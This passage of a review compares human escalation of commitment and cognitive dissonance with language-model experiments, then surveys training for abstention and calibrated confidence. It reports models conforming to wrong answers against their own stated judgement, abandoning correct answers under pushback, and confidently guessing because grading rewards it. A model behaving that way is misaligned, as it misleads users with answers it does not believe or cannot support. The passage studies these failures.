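Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, tested the effects of responsibility and of good or bad results, using Polish translations of Staw's text. They recruited 425 people and kept the 365 who finished in a plausible time. Results explained 1.6 percent of the variation in investment, with more money going to successful divisions. Responsibility explained essentially none, alone or combined with bad results. They describe the effect of results as consistent with Staw's, but Staw's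 responsible students invested more after bad results.

They also left out the written justification, because writing one could improve people's memory of the details and make the results harder to interpret. But if explaining a choice helps commit people to it, leaving this step out would have made them less likely to keep investing after failure. Armstrong and colleagues asked for a written explanation and still found no extra investment after failure, so the omission is unlikely to account for every failed replication.

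*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The wider evidence on sunk costs is also mixed. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse effect in actual decisions.

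### Writing an answer down

Stating an opinion costs no money, so sunk costs and nearness to completion don't apply. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested how stating an answer affects later judgments. Participants judged the lengths of lines after learning that other people had given obviously wrong answers. Some wrote down their own answers before learning the others'. Of these, one group signed the sheet and expected to hand it in, a second expected to throw it away, and a third wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each answer.

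Participants who had written nothing gave in to the wrong majority most often. Those who wrote their answers on paper gave in much less, even when nobody else would see the sheet, so concern for reputation can't be the whole explanation. Writing on the erasable pad had a smaller effect, which may mean it matters whether the answer stays in view. Commitment also made these participants more accurate, because their first answers were usually right and the group was wrong.

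In four studies of investment decisions, Ronay (2016) found that overconfident people escalated their commitment to bad investments more when they decided in public but less when they decided in private. A reputation for being right matters more in front of others, so a confident person may find it easier to drop a bad investment when nobody is watching.

### Does saying something make people believe it?

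Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance predicts that people feel discomfort when their actions contradict their beliefs, and that they often reduce it by changing the belief. In a test of the theory, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks and then tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who were paid $1 to say this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who were paid $20. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who got only $1 had to persuade themselves that they had meant what they said.

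Later experiments varied participants' sense of choice instead of their payment. Participants are either reminded that they can refuse or simply told to write an essay against their own opinion. Dissonance should be stronger in those who are reminded, because nobody forced them to write it. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitude between the two groups.

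Both kinds of essay argued against the writer's opinion, and a third group wrote about something neutral. People who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to their essay's position than the neutral group did. Writing the argument therefore seems to have some effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that people change their minds to justify a free choice. The writers may have found some of their own arguments persuasive, or wanted to appear consistent.

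Researchers can also make people believe they made a choice they didn't make, which comes close to the random assignment that Staw's design lacks. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2014) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. When they saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had defended. Since they had originally preferred the other face, the change must have come from the false belief about their choice, the explanation they gave, or both.

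### Moving dots

People also stick to a first answer in judgements that have nothing to do with self-image. Mehrdad Jazayeri and Anthony Movshon (2007) showed people a cloud of dots drifting in roughly one direction. Participants first judged whether the motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. On some trials they then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates were too far from the line, on the side they had just chosen.

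Jazayeri and Movshon thought the bias came from preparing for the first task, which was to decide which side of a line the motion was on. For that decision, the brain should rely most on neurons tuned to directions some way off the line, since their activity differs most between the two sides. If the brain weights the neurons the same way when it estimates the direction, the estimate will shift away from the line.

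Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli proposed instead that people treat the choice itself as true when they make the estimate. Call the actual direction θ, measured in degrees clockwise of the line, and the noisy impression of it m. An observer who uses all the evidence reports

average of θ, given m

An observer who has answered "clockwise" and now takes that answer for granted reports

average of θ, given m and θ > 0

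Suppose an observer's best guess is that the dots are moving 2 degrees clockwise, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. "Clockwise" is then only 58 percent likely to be right. If the observer chooses "clockwise" and rules out every anticlockwise direction, the estimate moves from 2 degrees to about 8.7. If the best guess had been 20 degrees, "clockwise" would have been 98 percent likely to be right, and the estimate would have moved by only about half a degree. The distortion is largest when the first choice is least certain. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that showing Gemma its own answer had the largest effect when its first choice was least certain.

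The observer in this model errs because it treats a guess as a fact, as in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize in the box, not because it has a reputation to protect or feels discomfort. This error ensures that the estimate never contradicts the choice, but it makes the estimate less accurate, and much less accurate when the choice was wrong.

Bharath Chandra Talluri and colleagues (2018) studied how people weigh evidence that arrives after a choice. Participants saw one display of moving dots, chose a side, saw a second display, and then estimated the average direction of both. The second display influenced their estimates more when it agreed with their choice. The same happened when people averaged numbers. Since the experimenters decided what everyone saw, the bias came from how participants weighted the evidence, not from seeking only evidence that supported their choice.

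In three investment experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found that people who had received bad news about their decision did not search for information in a biased way, contrary to a widely cited earlier study. Giving people more information may therefore do little good if they discount whatever contradicts their choice.

### What helps people let go

The usual advice, which follows from Staw's results, is to have a different person make the second decision. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation, whereas most of the earlier evidence had come from students. The results conditionally supported separating the two decisions, but did not support another of Staw's recommendations, to reduce the risk that comes with a project's failure.

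However, a new decision-maker may still be committed to the old decision. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports that people invested more in another person's failing decision when they felt a psychological connection to that person, for instance after taking their point of view. If Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right about preferences, replacing the decision-maker will also do little when the successor favours the same option, as the first manager's deputy might. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists a 2022 study of changing responsibility with a mixed outcome in its replication record for Staw's original paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

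Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that escalation fell when people were judged by how they made a decision instead of by how it turned out. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as possible but did not reproduce the effects. The researchers then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability, and FORRT records the replication as a whole as failed.

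Teaching people about sunk costs has had no clear effect either. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester, and 33 percent chose the more expensive trip. Among psychology students, 32 percent of those who had taken economics chose it, compared with 36 percent of those who hadn't. The question is a weak test of the teaching, though, because the answers may reflect a belief about quality more than a sunk cost. Białek and colleagues found that skill with numbers and a habit of reflection didn't predict escalation, but there was hardly any escalation in their experiment. Ronayne and colleagues, whose participants did stick with worse lottery tickets, found that the capacity for reflection made a significant difference.

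## The human investment experiment run on language models

In Staw's task, participants read a written case and then divide a sum of money, so a language model can do it much as Staw's students did. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave the task to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials of the original task and three variations.

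### The original task

In half of the first 2,000 trials, o4-mini made both investment decisions, as had the students in Staw's experiment who were responsible for the first decision. After the first decision, the researchers told it that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first decision. The table shows how much of the second investment of $20 million went to the division that had received the first.

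| Who made the first decision | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students gave a failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves, whereas o4-mini gave it less. The model's allocations depended far more on how the first investment had performed than on who had made it. In all four groups, it gave the better-performing division between $14.2 million and $15.4 million.

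Averaging each row gives a rough measure of bias toward the first decision, because the original division is ahead in half the cases and behind in the other half. An unbiased executive would give that division $10 million on average. o4-mini gave it $9.53 million after choosing it and $9.69 million after inheriting the choice, while Staw's students who had made the first choice themselves gave it about $11.1 million.

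The gap of $0.53 million after bad results is too large to be sampling noise, but its cause is unclear. Only the executive who had made the first decision was warned about losing the job, which may have made the model more cautious. That executive had also picked the division, whereas the researchers picked the predecessor's at random. This should have increased investment, because the model was more likely to favour a division it had chosen. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised this problem about the human experiment, but o4-mini still invested less when it had made the first decision.

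Staw's students also had to justify their first choice in writing. Barkett and colleagues don't describe a step like this, so the context may have contained no argument for the model to defend.

### Did the model know the experiment?

Psychologists have written about Staw's experiment for fifty years, and the prompts kept its division names and dates (1967 and 1972). o4-mini may therefore have recognised the task and the answer that textbooks recommend.

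*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether sunk costs influence the open model gpt-oss-120B. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented a routine task. The scenario was either a textbook business case or an invented project. In people, earlier spending raises the share who continue investing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, it made no difference in nine of the twelve conditions and a difference of less than 2 points in the other three.

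Familiarity with the textbook scenario therefore can't explain why this model showed no sunk-cost effect. But the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If a model stops nearly every time for that reason, the experiment can't detect a weak effect of the money already spent.

Naming an experiment in the prompt sometimes changes the result. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judged the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and they went along with it about 37 percent of the time. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine task, but it conformed 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In some responses it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt. A model may therefore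 reproduce a famous human result because the prompt identifies the experiment, although Bose notes that the name could also work simply as an instruction to conform.

An older survey found a weak effect in the same direction as in humans. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in made-up management scenarios. Its escalation test attributed a past decision to the model in one version and to someone else in the other. GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. On a separate test of status quo bias, the models on average preferred change.

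### Advisers and pairs of agents

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now planned either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its "support", but it is unclear whether this means support for the vice-president's plan or for the original division. Both readings give odd results. If it means the plan, o4-mini backed leaving a successful division 86 percent of the time but leaving a failing one only 13 percent of the time. If it means the division, o4-mini favoured a successful one 86 percent of the time when the vice-president wanted to leave it but only 6 percent when the vice-president wanted to stay. On either reading, o4-mini never supported putting more money into a failing division in the 500 trials where the vice-president wanted to do so.

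The third study had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages after a first investment had failed. They escalated in 46.2 percent of trials (115 of 249) when one was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2 percent (249 of 251) when they were peers who decided jointly.

These figures need checking against the raw data. If hierarchy made no difference, about 182 of the 364 escalations would fall in each group, but the paper gives this expected number as 68, which is the correct figure for trials *without* escalation. If the two labels had been swapped throughout, only 2 of the 251 peer trials would have escalated. A slip in one sentence is more likely, because the abstract and the results table both give the high rate. But the discussion also describes the decisions in the first three studies as rational, which doesn't fit a rate of 99 percent. In the table,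 the average share of money for the consumer division is also identical to the escalation rate in each group. Those shares would average 73 percent overall, but the paper reports 49 percent.

Even if the peer result is real, it may not come from attachment to a failed decision. Two agents that readily agree with each other could settle on whatever one of them proposes first. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that conformity, apparent expertise, a dominant speaker and persuasive rhetoric all substantially changed the decisions of an agent that consulted others. Any peer effect in o4-mini might also be weaker or absent in other models. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when peer pressure exceeded 70 percent, while GPT-4o-mini did so at 40 to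 50 percent.

Testing whether discussion causes escalation would require a comparison with a single agent that reads the same case and writes as much before it decides. In some trials, the agents should also discuss a predecessor's failed investment, because the agents in the third study were always responsible for the failed investment.

### A character with reasons to persist

The last study skipped the first decision and cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years while it declined and a rival division gained ground. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division. The executive was also getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, and risked losing job and reputation. In 2,000 trials, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

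Barkett and colleagues ran no control without these pressures. They compared the average only with an even split, which is a poor guide to what the model would otherwise have done, since in the first study it gave a failing division about a quarter of the money. They also changed the biography, the budget and the task structure at once, so the rise from a quarter to two-thirds could come from any of these.

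Some of the pressures are ordinary reasons to invest. If an executive's stock options depend on a division, the executive gains if it recovers, and the prompt told the model to weigh its reputation and legacy. o4-mini may have just played the role well. The model had also made no earlier choice of its own, so the result can't measure lock-in.

The 2,000 trials provide less evidence than one might expect from that many. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60 percent, so at least about half of the trials must have produced one of these two figures.

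*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put simulated characters through three classic psychology experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. Characters built on theories of attitude change showed the patterns seen in people, but a minimal version showed no attitude change in any condition. In those simulations, the effect depended on what the researchers had written into the character. Barkett and colleagues could run a similar check by removing the pressures one at a time, or by having the executive champion the successful division.

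### Failed searches

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on a task closer to their everyday use. An agent had to answer a question by searching a small set of documents about invented people and events. One question asks which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The answer is in documents about a delegation to the event, and the documents about its organising committee don't help to find it.

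The researchers gave some agents a record of ten searches along the dead end, others an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and others no record. They counted how many agents reached the useful documents. Qwen3-Next did so in every trial with no record, in 87 percent after irrelevant searches, and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. In seven of the other eight models, the dead end lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with irrelevant searches, while the eighth, MiniMax M2.5, showed no effect.

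In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu summarised the same dead-end steps in the user's message and attributed them either to the agent or to a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching in any of ten models. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less when the steps were attributed to a previous assistant, which is the opposite of the human pattern but could be chance.

The dead end probably did harm through its content, which supplied names to search for next. The agent was also prompted to continue from where it had left off. The ten earlier steps didn't count towards its limit of 12 searches and document openings, so they didn't reduce the searching it could still do, whereas a person who had spent a week on the wrong archive would have lost that time.

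### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The experiments on cognitive dissonance are more relevant to early assertions, because the model writes an argument before giving its opinion. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. They then asked it to rate Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia, and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

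GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay it had written even when it had no choice about which kind to write. In a second experiment with 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues ordered GPT-4o to write a positive or negative essay in half the cases. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations when they gave an order and 2.32 when they offered a choice, so about three-quarters of the larger gap was present without any choice.

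Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may come from favourable text making more favourable text likely. They argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, and they take that effect as a sign that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self. Better essays don't seem to explain the effect, because it remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of essay quality.

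A sense of choice made no significant difference in the large experiment on people by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, so GPT-4o fits the textbook account of dissonance better than their participants did. One possible reason is that GPT-4o recognised the design, since its training text contains many descriptions of the textbook result and the instruction about free choice is standard in such experiments. That explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to have a self, but the experiment didn't test it.

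In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment three times, varying who supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the essay's position whether it had written the essay or the user had pasted it in. A model that shifts after reading someone else's essay isn't justifying its own behaviour, so the basic effect can be explained without dissonance.

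Their criticism is weaker on the effect of choice, because they didn't repeat the second experiment. Their claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's is too broad, given that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence in answers placed in the model's own turn. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance, not as sentient, and they present new data against the criticism. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that it was still an open question whether other models would show the effect and what mechanism produces it.

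### People and models compared

Staw's students later invested more when they had made the first choice themselves, while o4-mini invested slightly less. Replications with people have been mixed, so the contrast is less sharp than these results suggest. Models do keep some earlier choices, as Gemma did with its answers about latitude. They may do so when nothing in the context clearly refutes the choice. o4-mini had read five years of figures showing that its choice had failed, while Gemma was told at most that an adviser disagreed.

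Telling a model that earlier work was its own has an inconsistent effect. Gemma's reluctance to switch disappeared when the prompt credited its answer to another model, but crediting failed searches to another assistant changed nothing. A list of searches doesn't state an answer, so it gives a model less to be consistent with. Where attribution matters, what the prompt says about authorship may matter more than who actually wrote the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured options that matched whichever identity the prompt had given them, even a false one. People can also defend a choice they never made, as in the experiment with swapped photographs. However, those people had been deceived about something they remembered doing, while a model in a new conversation can rely only on what the prompt tells it.

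When resources have already been sunk, language models resemble people only in behaviour, if at all. Failed searches kept agents on the wrong path even though the searches were free, and money already spent had no effect on gpt-oss-120B. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested Centaur, a model trained on data from human psychology experiments to imitate people, in a game about filling fishing nets. People tend to stay with a goal too long in this game, but Centaur abandoned its goals more often than the game required. This may partly reflect its trouble producing valid answers.

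The effect of an audience on models is largely unknown. In Ronay's study, overconfident investors escalated more in public than in private, but none of the model experiments varied the audience alone. In the first o4-mini study, the model was warned about senior management only when it was responsible for the first choice, and it invested less in that condition.

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to contrary advice. People who had committed to an answer tended to resist advice that contradicted it, whereas Gemma gave such advice too much weight even when its own answer was visible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned most of its correct answers when told it was wrong. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) presented four models with conflicting evidence about 12 health claims and found that some were much easier to persuade than others, although none moved much on clearly false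 claims.

An experimenter can delete a model's earlier answer completely, which is impossible with a person. The nearest human equivalent is to bring in a new decision-maker, who may have different preferences. Telling a model to disregard its earlier text is a poor substitute for deleting it, as GPT-4o's ratings of Putin show.

A shared mechanism is most plausible where both people and models treat an earlier guess as evidence. Suppose a model counts its own visible answer as a second opinion that is right 75 percent of the time. This triples the odds in favour of the answer, which raises confidence of 55 percent to 79 percent but confidence of 90 percent only to 96 percent. The effect is therefore largest when the first judgement is least certain, as it was in Gemma and in Stocker and Simoncelli's account of the moving dots.

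The fit is weak evidence, though, because confidence near 100 percent has little room to rise whatever the mechanism. Researchers could test the idea more directly by showing people and models a first answer from an equally accurate stranger. If an earlier answer influences them only as information, the stranger's answer should have the same effect as their own.

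## Training models to hold back an uncertain answer

A wrong answer can't influence later text if the model never writes it. An unsure model could instead say so, ask a question, or keep working. Developers can train models to do this, but the usual way of grading them discourages it, because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

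The same researchers, most of them from OpenAI, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the score per 100 questions if each wrong answer cancels a right one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
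| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When prompted to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it held back more answers, not because it lacked knowledge that o4-mini had.

Training can create the same incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding only right answers quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident.

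### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and abstaining scores zero. If the answer has a chance p of being right, then:

average score for answering = p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.75. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9. With no penalty, the model should always guess.

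Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. In the 2026 paper, they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent but lowered its accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

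Stating the penalty wasn't enough by itself. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The threshold works only if the model has a good estimate of p. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 assigned such high probabilities to its wrong answers that a threshold of 0.75 would have allowed most of them.

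### Training with a penalty

The simplest remedy is to penalize wrong answers in the training reward. *TruthRL* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which kept the abstention rate at a meaningful level. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, regardless of what the user needs.

These three rewards can also teach a model to abstain too much. The usual training method compares each response with other responses to the same question. If they all abstain, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *KARL* (2026) found that training with the three rewards could collapse in this way. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such a collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal to penalise errors.

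Training one model to follow different thresholds is even harder. An earlier attempt put the required confidence level in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model behaved the same at every level. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to a step that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are wrong and half abstain, a penalty of 1 gives an average reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each wrong response gets a training signal of (−1 + 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. With a penalty of 9, the signal is (−9 + 4.5) / 4.5, which is also −1, so the larger penalty does not discourage wrong answers any more strongly.

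He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then threatened to destabilise the training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high confidence levels. Scaling the rewards together leaves the threshold unchanged. As the confidence level required by the instruction rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, short of the 90 percent target.

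Based on these averages, the model would give roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions at the lowest level, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the highest. At the highest level, the model therefore gives up 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones. This greatly improves its score if an error loses 9 points, but lowers it if errors carry no penalty.

Abstaining loses fewer correct answers when the model can identify its weak ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that favours expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. The model then abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent relative to its earlier level. Most of the answers it withheld would therefore have been wrong.

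### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also give its answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this honestly with the reward

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

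Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The average reward for stating 0.6 is

0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36

and for stating 0.95 it is

0.6 − (0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.24

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p, which makes the reward p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

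A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive if the calibration penalty is squared, but not if it is logarithmic. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest confidence of 0.6 would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

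Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on maths problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training set and reward | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error |
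|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, with confidence penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the trained tasks and roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar ones. But the remaining error of 0.21 is still large, equal to the gap between stating 80 percent confidence and being right 59 percent of the time.

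Some versions of this training reduced accuracy. When Damani and colleagues first showed the maths model 500 worked examples of how to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8 percent, below the untrained model's 47.8 percent. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also found that existing calibration methods lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

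This reward doesn't teach a model to hold back. An answer with a 5 percent chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero on average if the model reports that confidence accurately, so the model always answers. In the format Damani and colleagues use, the model writes its answer before it analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. A user can ignore a low-confidence answer, but the answer stays in the model's context, where it can still affect later reasoning.

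### Waiting for the missing facts

Abstaining should matter most in conversations, because models that answered before they had all the facts tended to score lower. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained three small Qwen models on maths and programming problems that a user reveals piece by piece. In most training conversations, the user eventually supplied all the facts and the model earned a point for a correct final answer. In a tenth of them, the user withheld some facts and the model earned a point for abstaining. The conversations grew longer as the model improved.

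Qwen3-8B's average score on problems split across a conversation rose from 50.6 to 60.6 percent, while its score with all the pieces in one message stayed at about 81 percent. It abstained in 73.4 percent of conversations with missing facts, up from 33.5 percent. Its scores also rose on two kinds of task that weren't in the training: writing database queries (46.1 to 63.2 percent) and calling software functions (48.5 to 52.3 percent).

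Li and colleagues also varied how many of the training conversations had missing facts. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's score in split conversations as a share of its score when it gets everything at once.

| Training conversations with missing facts | Share of one-message score kept | Abstained when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
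| 10 percent | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30 percent | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50 percent | 27.4% | 92.8% |

When half the training conversations were unsolvable, the model learned to abstain almost regardless of the information it had. With 10 percent unsolvable, it scored 13.1 points higher than the untrained model. Training on split conversations added 5.5 of those points, and the reward for abstaining added the other 7.6.

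We would expect those 7.6 points if early guesses do harm and the training prevents them. But the reward depends only on the model's last reply, so training may also have taught it to combine facts better or to rely less on its earlier answers. Li and colleagues could separate these effects by inserting wrong early answers into the trained model's own turns. If the extra gain disappeared, that would mean it came from keeping guesses out of the context.

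An early guess does not always bind the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a probe to detect when a question lacks necessary facts, and software then prompts the model to ask for them. In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each, but the user left out the donation at first. The probe did not detect the missing fact, and Qwen3.5-9B answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected its answer to $108.

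Forcing models to ask questions can also prolong the exchange. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any attempt to answer until the model had asked three questions. The models then took more turns than the rule required. In fine-tuning experiments on finance questions, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) found that using a clarification well matters at least as much as knowing when to ask for it.

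### Does the reasoning stay open?

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if it never revises its first guess. Suppose it begins every response with a guess, defends that guess regardless of what it finds while reasoning, and ends by stating 60 percent confidence. If 60 percent of its guesses are right, its calibration error is zero. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised process of this kind, in which the first guess shapes all the reasoning and the model states its confidence only at the end.

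The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for right answers gave far too high a probability to the words of its final answer. They attribute this to the model having typically settled on that answer during its reasoning. For the model trained with the confidence penalty, they measured accuracy and stated confidence, but not whether it would abandon a wrong opening statement. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

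Gai and colleagues did measure reasoning after training, using a reward for reaching the right answer gradually. They forced ten answers at each of six points in a response and recorded the share that were right. If c₂₀ is that share after 20 percent of the reasoning, the penalty is proportional to

0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

A response that is right throughout scores 0, and one that becomes right just after the 40 percent mark gets a better score, −0.9.

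They trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles that combine four numbers to reach a target. On the harder puzzles, accuracy was 61.1 percent with this penalty, compared with 19.1 percent with ordinary training. The penalty also reduced the share of responses with a logical flaw from 93.5 percent to 45.5 percent. On the easier puzzles, accuracy was only 2 points higher, but the average score was −0.444 instead of −0.276, which means the right answer emerged later in the reasoning.

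A model that commits to an answer later isn't necessarily more open to other answers, though. A model can also improve this score by getting worse at answering immediately, and the penalty applies even when a model correctly sees the answer at once. Some of the accuracy gain also came from the partial credit the method gives to wrong responses that reach the right answer along the way. When Gai and colleagues removed that credit, the gain on the harder puzzles was 24 points instead of 42.

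The forced answers show when the right answer becomes available to the model, but not how strongly a wrong answer it has already written influences its later reasoning. To measure that influence, researchers could give the same wrong openings to a model with this training and one without it, and compare how often each recovers.

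## Training models to recover from a wrong start

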